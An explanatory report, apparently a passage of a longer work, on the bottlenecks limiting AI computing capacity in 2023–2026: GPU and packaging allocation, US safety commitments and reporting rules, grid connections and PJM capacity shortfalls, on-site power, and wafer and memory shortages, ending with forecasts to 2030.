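TSMC divided its packaging capacity among chip designers, Nvidia divided its GPUs among cloud companies and other large buyers, and the cloud companies rented GPUs to developers. Any of these suppliers could delay a developer's access to GPUs.

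Huang told investors in February 2024 that "we allocate fairly" (Fortune, 2024). In an April 2026 interview summarized on the forum SemiWiki, he said that Nvidia serves customers in the order they commit, based on their forecasts and purchase orders, and does not sell to the highest bidder. If so, some customers would have paid more for a new H100 than Nvidia charged, and a place in the queue was itself valuable.

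Huang had a reason to call his own system fair, and some customers did much better than others. An executive at CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, told VentureBeat that leading AI labs had been using its H100s since April 2023, while Google's customers would have to wait until the fourth quarter and Amazon's probably would too. Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave and, according to the executive, in no other cloud provider. This doesn't prove favoritism, since the executive was promoting his company and said Nvidia had invested because CoreWeave got more performance out of its chips.

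Money alone did not let buyers skip the queue for GPUs. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, told analysts in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's Jensen Huang out to dinner and "begged" him for more, according to Fortune (2024). "Please take our money," Ellison recalled saying. Musk also got chips for xAI by diverting some that Tesla was supposed to use for its self-driving software, at the risk of angering Tesla's shareholders.

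The shortage therefore gave suppliers leverage, which they used. Wei said his customers most wanted "supply assurance", and companies that rented out H100s provided it in return for years of guaranteed income. A government in the same position could have asked for safety testing or better security.

### What the US government asked developers for

On July 21, 2023, the day after Wei described the packaging shortage, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

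- to test models internally and with outside experts, including for biological and cyber risks
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments
- to protect unreleased model weights
- to reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities
- to help users recognize AI-generated audio and images
- to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- to prioritize research on bias, privacy and other risks to society
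- to develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others already released. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

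The text of the commitments contains no offer of chips or computing time and no threat to withhold them. The only visible pressure on the companies was the administration's promise to seek new laws. Some of the commitments were easy to accept. Companies already had good reason to guard model weights, for example, which the text calls "core intellectual property". Emerson measures power by the resistance it overcomes, and by that test the commitments are weak evidence of any leverage.

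Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, made some reporting compulsory. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with both civilian and military uses (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

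Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in less than 12 days.

Developers' access to chips did not depend on meeting these duties. A developer had to report however long it had waited for its chips, and reporting did not get it chips from Nvidia any sooner. The order came closest to conditional access in a section on foreigners. It directed Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would have to cut off foreign resellers that failed to report when foreign customers trained large models, but American developers faced no similar threat.

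The order also set up a pilot program to give researchers access to shared computing resources. It directed Commerce to promote competition in the semiconductor industry, on the grounds that the availability of chips was critical to competition in AI.

The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, which also lets presidents direct scarce materials to national defense. During the chip shortage, the Biden administration used the act to collect information and left suppliers to decide who got the chips. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, objected even to this, arguing that earlier administrations had used the act to deal with actual supply and production crises and that Biden had no authority to regulate AI with it. An attempt to ration GPUs in return for safety commitments would probably have met much stronger opposition. President Trump rescinded the order on January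 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

A bargain over chips could have been worth a lot to a developer. If the government had been able to deliver 10,000 H100s eight months early, roughly the drop in waiting times between autumn 2023 and early 2024, the developer could have avoided renting that many in the meantime. Renting them would have cost about $275 million at $4.70 an hour each, if the developer could find them at all. But the offer would have lost its value quickly. Waits were around eleven months when Biden signed the order, and they were already falling when the 90-day deadline for the reporting rules passed in late January 2024.

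The government also had no H100s to offer and no routine way to block their sale to domestic buyers. It could refuse a license to export chips, but Nvidia needed no permission to sell them to Microsoft or Meta.

The US government did have subsidies to offer TSMC. Liu told investors in July 2023 that the company was seeking as much government subsidy as it could get for its factories abroad, including one under construction in Arizona. In principle, officials could have asked for a say over scarce packaging capacity in return. But subsidizing the Arizona factory would not in itself have eased the H100 shortage, because the factory was going to make wafers, which were not what limited Nvidia's supply, and TSMC had just postponed the start of production there to 2025.

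## 2025–26: grid connections, generating equipment and powered sites

As TSMC packaged more accelerators in 2025, at least one of the largest buyers ran out of places to plug them in. That November, the podcast host Brad Gerstner asked Satya Nadella of Microsoft whether he agreed with Jensen Huang that there was no chance of a glut of computing capacity in the next two to three years. Nadella answered that his biggest problem was power, according to Tom's Hardware. He said that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was already his problem.

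He used "power" to mean getting "the builds done fast enough close to power", so he was talking about buildings as well as electricity. He was speaking only for Microsoft; according to Patel, Google was short of chips at about the same time.

### How a data center gets connected

Most homes and businesses draw electricity from local distribution lines. A data center that needs more than about 20 MW usually connects to the high-voltage transmission system instead, and engineers must first check that the extra load won't overload lines or substations elsewhere. RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from an American energy nonprofit, describes a process that varies by region but usually runs like this:

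1. The developer tells the local utility where it wants to build, how many megawatts it needs, at what voltage and by when.
2. Together they send a formal request to the company that owns the transmission lines, sometimes with a fee.
3. In a feasibility study, that company's engineers estimate a rough cost and date.
4. In a system impact study, they simulate the grid with the new load on it, including at the summer and winter peaks, and work out which upgrades it needs and who should pay.
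5. In a facilities study, they produce construction designs, equipment specifications and a schedule.
6. The developer signs an interconnection agreement and often posts financial security.
7. The utility builds the upgrades while the developer builds its own electrical equipment. After final tests, the site can draw power.

Some upgrades link the site to the nearest substation and include transformers, circuit breakers and short stretches of line. Others strengthen the wider grid and, where it is congested, can be far from the site. The whole process takes several months to several years.

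The studies alone can take up to two years. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, puts them at 3 to 12 months for traditional utilities outside the regional electricity markets, 6 to 18 months for cooperatives, and 6 to 24 months for utilities inside those markets. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab report (Kahrl and Frick 2026), found that only three regional grid operators (in Texas, New York and the central states) had a process designed for large loads. Elsewhere, procedures differ between utilities, and some timetables may be improvised.

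The restudies that slowed the queue in Texas are hard to avoid, because many requests there are for 1 GW or more, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). Developers also cause some restudies by moving the connection point or asking for power much earlier than planned. Even after ERCOT approves the studies, a site needs separate approval before it can draw power.

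The way engineers study grid connections adds to the wait. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that they assume everything on the grid draws power at once, so they call for upgrades that the grid would need only in rare hours. A data center willing to use less power in those hours might need fewer upgrades, but standard studies don't account for that.

The utility then has to get the equipment. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, reports that utilities commonly tell a developer they can deliver, say, 500 MW in 2027, then change the date to 2029 because they can't get large transformers and high-voltage breakers any sooner. By then the developer may have posted a large letter of credit, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delay, a two-year delay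 on 500 MW costs about $5 billion.

### Turbines and transformers that take three to four years

A grid connection is of little use if the region has too few power plants. Connection studies don't check for this, which planners and electricity markets deal with separately. New plants have also become slow to build. PJM, the largest US grid operator, reports in its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) that gas turbines, and the transformers that raise a plant's output to grid voltage, now take nearly three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. The time needed to develop a gas plant has grown from 24 months to 44.

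A gigawatt of new demand can appear within 12 to 18 months. If development of a gas plant and a data center began on the same day, the data center would be ready more than two years earlier.

New plants also need their own grid connections. The median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). As a result, very little dependable supply can arrive soon. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues checked construction sites using satellite images and found too few gas plants far enough along to add even 10 GW a year in 2026 or 2027.

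### A 6.5 GW shortfall at the largest grid operator

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds capacity auctions, in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year in return for payment. It aims to buy enough capacity that a shortage should force it to cut off customers only once in ten years. The auction of December 2025, for the year starting in June 2027, missed that target by 6,517 MW. It was the first auction in which the region as a whole fell short, according to PJM (2025); the previous one had exceeded the target by 139 MW.

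Most of the change came from higher demand. Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, a presentation to PJM's members, attributes a 5,250 MW rise in forecast peak demand between the two auctions to large new loads. PJM multiplies that forecast by a factor that allows for reserves, and it had also raised the factor slightly. Higher demand added roughly 4,900 MW to the target and the larger reserve added roughly 1,400 MW, for a total of about 6,300 MW.

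Paying more would not have closed the gap at once. The price reached its legal cap of about $333 per megawatt per day, and PJM rejected only about 810 MW of offers for exceeding it. Had PJM accepted them, the region would still have been about 5,700 MW short. PJM adds that the cap may have encouraged some owners to sell to neighboring regions instead, so it could have reduced supply by more than 810 MW.

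The next auction, in July 2026, again cleared at the price cap and fell 6,831 MW short. It attracted only 525 MW of new capacity, compared with 774 MW in December, according to Utility Dive. PJM (2026) says that a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean it will be unable to serve its customers. Its reserve margin would be 14.7%, below its target of about 20%, and it would run a higher risk of having to cut off power to some customers.

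The shortfall is therefore good evidence that PJM lacked spare capacity for 2027 to 2029, but weaker evidence about what limited developers in 2025. The shortfall also depends on a demand forecast that may include data centers nobody will build. PJM began filtering these out in 2025. According to Kahrl and Frick, PJM now counts a large load due within three years only if the developer has committed to construction or to buying the electricity.

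PJM and its critics disagree about why more power plants aren't being built. PJM says it has fixed its queue for connecting plants and that the obstacles are now equipment, financing and local permits. About 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and have either signed a connection agreement or been offered one. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. Works in Progress blames the queue, where gigawatts of renewable projects have sat for five years or more, and calculates that connecting 30% of them would have cut the cost of a 2025 auction by 63%.

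PJM has a reason to defend its procedures, but both explanations are probably right for different plants. PJM says a plant opening by June 2027 would probably have had to apply between 2015 and 2021, when the old queue was in use. A developer that applies today can expect to get through the queue in one to two years, and then to wait longer than that for a turbine.

### Fewer new projects in late 2025

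Developers also started to propose fewer data centers. They added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, according to research by the energy analysts Wood Mackenzie reported in Fortune (Munis 2026, *‘A bend in the trajectory’*). Wood Mackenzie's Ben Hertz-Shargel attributed the drop to utilities' inability to build power plants and lines fast enough.

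The drop in new proposals is consistent with a power shortage, but also with less speculation. Total plans were still 241 GW at the end of the year, 159% more than at the start, and only a third of the projects were in active development. Hertz-Shargel himself said that companies were concentrating on the projects they had instead of endlessly adding new ones. A developer that does this may still want as much power as before, so counts of new proposals are as unreliable a measure of demand as the grid queues.

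### Short of energy, or short of connections?

Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty delivering it to them. Much of the grid is idle when demand is below its peak. In Texas, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half of 2024.

Power plants in PJM's region could easily supply a hypothetical 500 MW data center on a mild night in April. At dawn on a freezing day in January, when heaters are running and solar panels produce little, PJM might have to use its reserves. If the transformer for the site hasn't arrived, the data center gets no power from the grid in either month.

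These problems have different remedies. If the data center agreed to use less power on the few worst mornings, PJM would need less extra capacity to serve it, but the site would still need the transformer. A spare transformer would let the utility connect the site, but PJM's reserves would shrink further unless somebody built a power plant or used less power at the peak.

Capacity shortages can delay grid connections, because utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, made this point in Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). He expected data centers would have to wait years for full service or accept a connection the utility could interrupt, which he thought more likely than widespread blackouts.

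So the United States had plenty of electricity over a whole year, but in 2025 and 2026 developers could not get enough firm power at particular sites by the dates they needed it. Nadella's complaint about getting builds done "fast enough" is consistent with this.

### Why Epoch AI thinks power is a smaller problem

CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* takes the strongest view of the shortage, stating that power, not silicon, sets the upper bound on how quickly companies can deploy AI computing capacity. The paper lists slow grid connections and scarce transformers, and cites ASML's warning that energy use could limit AI training. But it doesn't compare the supply of power with the supply of chips, so it doesn't establish which is the tighter limit.

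Epoch AI argued the opposite in December 2025. It assumed that American AI data centers would need 100 GW by 2030, then added up how much power different sources could supply.

The first source is gas. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest makers of gas turbines, planned to build over 200 GW of turbines between them by 2030. American customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If they received similar shares of the turbines, they would get between 40 and 80 GW, and grid planners would count on about four-fifths of that at peak demand. Epoch AI replies that AI companies could buy turbines ordered for other uses, and that manufacturers could expand further if customers paid them to.

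Solar could add more power. At the 2024 rate, installers would put up 200 GW in five years. Epoch AI counts this as only about 40 GW of data center capacity because the sun doesn't always shine. Developers could also build off-grid solar farms with batteries and some gas backup, perhaps in about two years. But as far as Epoch AI knew, nobody had yet planned a gigawatt data center powered mainly by solar.

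The largest and least certain source of power is the grid's own spare capacity, which is 76 GW if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25% and 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. Epoch AI acknowledges that it's hard to know how such a new practice would work at that scale. When PJM proposed that some data centers accept cuts in emergencies, technology companies objected strongly to the terms.

Even if power prices tripled, AI developers would still spend much less on power than on chips, so they can afford ways of getting electricity that an ordinary customer would reject.

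Data center construction so far supports Epoch AI's view. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center, measured by the power available to its computers, has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The power shortage clearly hasn't set a fixed limit on data center size, though developers might have grown even faster with easier access to power.

Delays can still be common. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, told Osmonbekov that 50% to 60% of data center projects would take longer than the one to two years companies hope for. This fits Epoch AI's forecast that power problems will add months to construction if most of the late projects are not very late.

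### Power plants beside the data center

xAI showed how much time on-site generation can save. When its Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines and ran partly off the grid for months while the utility upgraded the connection, according to Works in Progress. The same article reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, either to open sooner or to improve reliability.

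Until recently, reliability was a reason to avoid generating on site. The grid draws on thousands of power plants, so one breakdown hardly matters, whereas a data center with its own plant has to pay for spare generators. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, data centers were traditionally designed to have power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. Many of Meta's new AI data centers are designed for 99%, which allows up to three and a half days of outage a year and lets them do without backup generators that would cost about $1 billion per gigawatt.

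Developers have also found suppliers other than the makers of large turbines. Data center operators are aggressively buying fuel cells and piston engines, which are quicker to install. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that the limits on turbine production proved far easier to overcome than many had feared, and that used and resold turbines have become much more available.

Most on-site plants are temporary, meant to run until the grid connection is ready. Some are permanent, such as those at Meta's Ohio campus, which Meta designed never to connect to PJM's grid. Other sites use both grid power and their own generators. In Texas, a site could start with 100 MW from the grid and grow to 1,000 MW as its own generators come online, without ever drawing more than 100 MW from the grid.

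It is less clear how far the largest companies have committed to on-site plants. Munis reports that Wood Mackenzie found Google and Meta were choosing the grid over independent power plants, which helped explain why their spending would grow more slowly. Meta has many sites and may be using both. On-site plants also bring problems because they need fuel, equipment and permits, as Oracle found in New Mexico.

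### SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2028

The same SemiAnalysis article, from June 2026, contains the most detailed public forecast of how these shortages will develop. It has three parts.

The paper first estimates demand building by building, and projects that American data centers will add 21 GW of capacity in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030.

Next they estimate new supply by tracking 40,000 generating units and counting only the share of each new plant's capacity that a grid operator could depend on when supplies are tight. Developers will add over 20 GW of solar and over 20 GW of batteries a year, but little of that capacity is counted. Solar panels all produce at the same hours, so each new one helps less than the last, and a four-hour battery can't cover a six-hour shortage. Overall, new plants add only about 15 GW of dependable supply a year, rising to over 20 GW by the end of the decade.

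Finally they calculate headroom, the grid's spare capacity:

headroom = dependable supply − peak demand − required reserves

They find that headroom was already close to zero in mid-2026 and will turn negative by 2027. Even if data centers took all 15 GW of new supply in 2026, they would be 6 GW short, and factories and homes need more power too. They conclude that on-site generation will power well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

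SemiAnalysis sells the models behind this forecast, along with advice to investors on which equipment makers will gain from on-site power, so it profits when clients believe the shortage is serious and hard to understand. Readers can't check the national totals, but PJM's auctions support the forecast for one large region. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, also found that 13 of 23 areas could run short of capacity over the next decade.

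The forecast also assumes that data centers will need firm power. Negative headroom means a region has dropped below its required reserves, not that it has no electricity to sell. Data centers could unlock tens of gigawatts by cutting their use for some hours each year, but the forecast leaves this out on the expectation that commercial and regulatory obstacles will slow it down. Epoch AI is more optimistic about this.

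SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI differ most over demand. Epoch AI assumed that AI would need 100 GW in total by 2030, while SemiAnalysis expects data centers of all kinds to add 84 GW in that year alone. The dependable supply in SemiAnalysis' forecast adds up to about 85 GW from 2026 to 2030. That would cover much of what AI needs if Epoch AI is right about demand, even after other customers took their share, but perhaps only a third if SemiAnalysis is right.

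Despite their contrasting headlines, both expect developers to pay for a way around a shortage of grid power, so neither expects the shortage to stop data center construction. SemiAnalysis thinks the grid can't keep up, yet it expects developers to build four times as much in 2030 as in 2026. The grid could therefore be the binding constraint for a developer at a given site and still have little effect on how much computing capacity the industry has in 2030.

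### Why land is plentiful and powered sites are scarce

Land itself is plentiful, and data centers can be far from their users. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.5 million square kilometers of the United States are sunny enough for large solar farms.

A powered site needs a strong transmission line with spare capacity, a substation with the right transformers, and the permits to use them, or else a gas supply and generators. Very few parcels meet these requirements, and a developer can't wait a decade for a new transmission line. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told McKenzie in *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist* that builders added about 4,000 miles of new lines in 2013 but now add closer to 500 miles a year. Long lines cross many jurisdictions, and opponents in any of them can sue. Epoch AI mentions lines that needed approval from 1,700 landowners.

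Fiber-optic cable is much easier to build than power lines, so developers build where power is available. Amazon planned data centers next to nuclear plants in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft backed the reopening of an 800 MW plant at Three Mile Island. Fist doubted that existing plants had enough spare capacity for many more such deals. Even a site beside a working plant can take years to reach full power. Amazon's 1,200 MW data center at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas will do so by 2032, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

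OpenAI's Stargate project shows that sites can be found faster than they can be powered. OpenAI and Oracle found several locations for gigawatt data centers within about a year. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected the project to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating, all of it in Abilene. Six more sites were under construction. Developers pay for a powered site mainly to avoid the time that studies, permits and equipment orders take.

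## Silicon and memory in 2026, and what is expected to bind next

In early 2026, TSMC's chief executive and the analysts at SemiAnalysis both named silicon as the main limit on the AI boom, and a memory shortage was raising the price of ordinary computers. Companies already faced different limits in late 2025, when Google was short of TPUs while Microsoft was short of places to plug in its GPUs. Many accounts therefore oversimplify by describing a single shift, from a chip shortage in 2023–24 to a power shortage in 2025.

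### Customers told TSMC that silicon was the bottleneck

On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, C. C. Wei said he had asked some of the big cloud companies, which are his customers' customers, about power for their data centers. He said they had started working on it five or six years earlier. In the remarks quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, they told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should ignore everything else until he had solved that. Wei added that TSMC had also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and had found no problem so far.

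Wei is well placed to know how far orders exceed TSMC's output, but most of what he said about power was secondhand. A cloud company that wants more wafers has no reason to tell its supplier that its data centers may be late. His customers also had years to prepare, whereas a newer cloud company or a developer building its first large site did not start looking for power in 2020. Two months earlier, Satya Nadella had said that Microsoft couldn't plug in all its chips.

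But Wei had good reason to check what customers told him. TSMC was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in one year, and he said he was "very nervous" about it because misjudging demand would be a disaster for the company. He had spent three or four months asking customers whether their demand was real.

### Phones and accelerators compete for the same wafers

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March 2026 analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang estimated how tight supply was, focusing on TSMC's 3-nanometer process (N3). N3 came into use in 2023, mainly for phones and PCs, while most AI accelerators still used older processes. In 2026, the main accelerator families all moved to N3, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. So did the processors and network switches that go into the same racks.

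Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI companies can get more wafers quickly only by outbidding other buyers. That was easy when the leading American designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers, a broader category than N3. Taking every remaining N3 wafer would increase the supply for AI by two-thirds at the 2026 share, but by only a sixth at the 2027 share.

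Phone makers are the most likely to give up wafers. They were due to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and a quarter of those would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That is about 2 GW of computing capacity, by Patel's estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt. A transfer of 5% would yield 100,000 GPUs, or 0.4 GW. In both cases, Nvidia would also need memory and packaging to finish the GPUs.

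Packaging had become less of a constraint. TSMC was planning its CoWoS capacity around the number of N3 wafers it could make, since any extra packaging lines would sit idle. Customers could also turn to other packaging companies, such as Amkor, or to Intel's rival packaging method.

Making more wafers takes longer because TSMC has run out of cleanroom space. A cleanroom is a part of a chip factory where filters keep the air almost free of dust, since one particle can ruin a circuit. Chipmaking machines have to be in a cleanroom, so TSMC can't add machines until it has more space. In the meantime, it is moving some production steps to its other factories, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to run N3 at over 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

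Because new factories take years to build, Wei expected TSMC's 2026 investment to add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027, and much more in 2028 and 2029. The shortage therefore stems from decisions TSMC made when packaging was limiting chip supply. Its annual investment fell in 2023 and 2024, while its chairman was warning about a "short-term frenzy", and did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

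Stratechery argues that this caution was rational for TSMC and costly for everyone else. Building too much would leave TSMC with expensive, half-empty factories, whereas if it builds too little, the cloud companies lose sales and TSMC loses little as long as they have no other supplier. Its customers could change this by giving work to Samsung or Intel, but getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years, so a second supplier would help at the end of the decade at the earliest.

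### Why high-bandwidth memory uses three times the silicon

Both HBM and the ordinary memory in a laptop are types of DRAM, and manufacturers make them in the same factories. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that HBM4, the generation introduced in 2026, takes nearly four times as much.

A wafer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds fewer bits than a wafer of ordinary memory, mainly because connections and extra circuits take up space that could have held memory cells. Manufacturers drill thousands of vertical connections through each chip to pass data up and down the stack, and they add circuits to run a very wide link to the processor.

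The other reason is waste, because manufacturers stack 8 or 12 memory chips and one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of being added successfully, about 92% of 8-layer stacks will work but only 89% of 12-layer stacks, and every failure wastes good chips along with the bad one. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at speeds that its suppliers struggle to reach, so some working stacks will still be too slow.

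As a result, making more HBM reduces the total supply of memory. A manufacturer that moves 9% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM gives up nine units of ordinary memory and gets three units of HBM. Each generation of accelerators also needs more memory. Rubin carries 50% more HBM than Nvidia's original Blackwell chips, and Chiam and colleagues expect its successor, Rubin Ultra, to carry about four times as much as Rubin.

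In 2026 ordinary memory became so expensive that it was about as profitable as HBM, or more so, and HBM's higher prices no longer gave manufacturers a reason to switch to it. HBM buyers had fixed their prices in earlier contracts and would have to offer more to get extra supply. They seem to have done so for 2027. Micron, the only American company of the three that make HBM, has sold most of its 2027 supply at much higher prices, according to 鲍's *美光电话会*, a Chinese news report on its September earnings call.

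Micron's results show how severe the shortage has become. Its quarterly revenue rose to $54.2 billion, almost five times the figure a year earlier, and higher prices pushed its gross margin to 87% (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). The company expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, and told investors that it had no "line of sight" to a balance between supply and demand (Morales, *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*, 2026).

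Micron benefits when investors and customers believe the shortage will last, so its customers' payments are better evidence than its forecast. 鲍 reports that they have committed $32 billion to secure long-term supply, most of it in cash deposits. Some contracts run to 2031, and customers have claimed more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027. Unlike GPU rental prices, memory prices also indicate which input is scarce.

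PC makers have borne much of the cost. Memory has risen from about 15% of the cost of a PC to nearly 40%, and PC shipments fell 21% in the September quarter, according to *The Memory Crunch Is Crushing Microsoft Windows PC Sales* (Ehsan, 2026). The fall is partly due to the comparison with an unusually strong quarter a year earlier, when support for Windows 10 was ending. Micron's unit for consumer devices was its only one to ship less memory, according to *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* (Tom's Hardware).

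In March, Chiam and colleagues expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by 10% to 15%, too little to ease the shortage much. They also calculated that a 25% fall would free up an amount of ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Because HBM takes three times as many wafers for the same amount of memory, using the freed wafers to make it would meet only about a quarter of that demand, and manufacturers would also need the equipment to stack it.

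### What the cloud companies said in October 2026

By October, the largest cloud companies still couldn't meet demand, but they seldom said which input was holding them back.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). The shortage had already lasted past June 2026, the earliest end date Microsoft had given a year before (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*). The company invested $45.2 billion in the September quarter, although it had forecast more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood attributed the shortfall partly to delays in capacity that Microsoft was expecting from other companies.

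A data center could be late because it lacks a substation, a cooling system or servers, and Hood's explanation doesn't make clear which. It does show that money and orders were not enough to prevent delays. She also said that about three-quarters of the quarter's investment went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors and GPUs, and that higher memory prices had added to the cost. Microsoft may therefore have been paying more for memory because of the shortage while also waiting for buildings or power.

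Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the new capacity almost as quickly (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 2.3 million accelerators a year, so Amazon was clearly getting large numbers of chips and the power to run them. But it was still short of some input, since Jassy had said that its cloud capacity was booked for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*).

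Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in October 2025 that supply would stay tight through 2026. Its spending on property and equipment topped $51 billion in the September quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). This is evidence of strong demand for computing capacity, but the figure covers buildings as well as chips.

Capital does not yet appear to be the limit. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026 and plans to invest "meaningfully more" in 2027, even though its free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion. Investors are less comfortable with this spending than Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is, and the company's shares fell 7% after the announcement.

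### Why some companies lack chips and others lack power

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis analysts wrote that the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase". In June, other analysts at the firm wrote that the American grid had almost no spare capacity left and would fall short by 2027. The two findings are compatible because companies differ in what they have already secured, where they build and when they need chips and power.

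Suppose that in 2026 one company has contracts, signed years earlier, for 1.5 GW of power but can get chips for only 1 GW. Another has chips for 1 GW but only 0.6 GW of power, because its utility has delayed a substation. A governor who could speed up the substation could offer the second company something valuable, but nothing the first could use that year.

The second company could run all its chips if it rented 0.4 GW of the first company's spare power. These deals take time because the buildings have to suit the chips. The more easily companies can make such deals, the less a government gains from controlling any one grid connection.

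Location matters much more for power than for chips. A company can ship an accelerator to any site, so a shortage at TSMC affects buyers everywhere. Electricity is harder to move. A data center in PJM's region, where capacity auctions have fallen short, can't draw on a wind farm in west Texas, because Texas runs a largely separate grid.

A developer waiting for chips now may also be looking for power for 2029. Its complaints to TSMC about chips and to its utility about electricity can both be true because they concern different years.

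### China has more power and fewer advanced chips

China is constrained more by chips than by electricity. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds power plants much faster. But export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, so its factories have to make advanced processors with older equipment, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Chinese companies also have trouble getting HBM.

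Chips are probably the binding constraint for most Chinese developers. Plentiful electricity helps them a little, because it lets them run less efficient chips in larger numbers, but somebody still has to make those chips. China does have an advantage in power, which Jensen Huang gave as a reason it would win the AI race, but another gigawatt does little for developers while the country is short of chips.

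A Chinese official's promise of a faster grid connection would be of little value to a developer, but access to advanced chips would be very valuable. In January 2026, the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Stratechery. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also have a commercial reason to object.

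H200 exports would have only a limited effect on the American shortage. TSMC makes the H200 on an older process, so these chips don't use the N3 wafers that Rubin needs. But they use HBM, and each stack that goes into an H200 for China is unavailable for an American developer's accelerator.

### Forecasts to 2030

The main forecasts cover different inputs and rest on different assumptions.

| Period | Forecast | Main assumptions |
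|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | TSMC can't fully meet demand for advanced wafers (Chiam and colleagues) | AI demand keeps growing; new cleanrooms arrive too late |
| 2027–28 | Memory is scarcer than in 2026 (Micron) | AI demand keeps growing; manufacturers build only the cleanrooms now planned |
| 2028–29 | TSMC's output rises significantly and the gap narrows (Wei) | Factories open on time; AI demand grows as TSMC expects |
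| From 2028 | On-site generation powers well over half of new American data centers (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues) | Data centers need firm power; few agree to use less at peak times |
| By 2030 | American AI data centers can get the 100 GW they need (Epoch AI) | Developers pay more for power or use less at peak times |

These forecasts suggest that wafers and memory will limit many American developers through 2027. Around 2028, new factories should begin to ease the wafer shortage, just as the grid is expected to have no spare capacity. Power could then become the tighter limit again, at least for developers that depend on the grid. The tighter limit could also be memory, since Micron expects no relief by then and accelerators can't work without it.

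The forecasts of a power shortage and the wafer forecast depend on each other. SemiAnalysis expects construction to grow fourfold, which can happen only if manufacturers supply the chips to fill the new data centers. If new chip factories open late, data centers will need less power than forecast. If developers can't power their new data centers, they will need fewer of the wafers TSMC is rushing to make.

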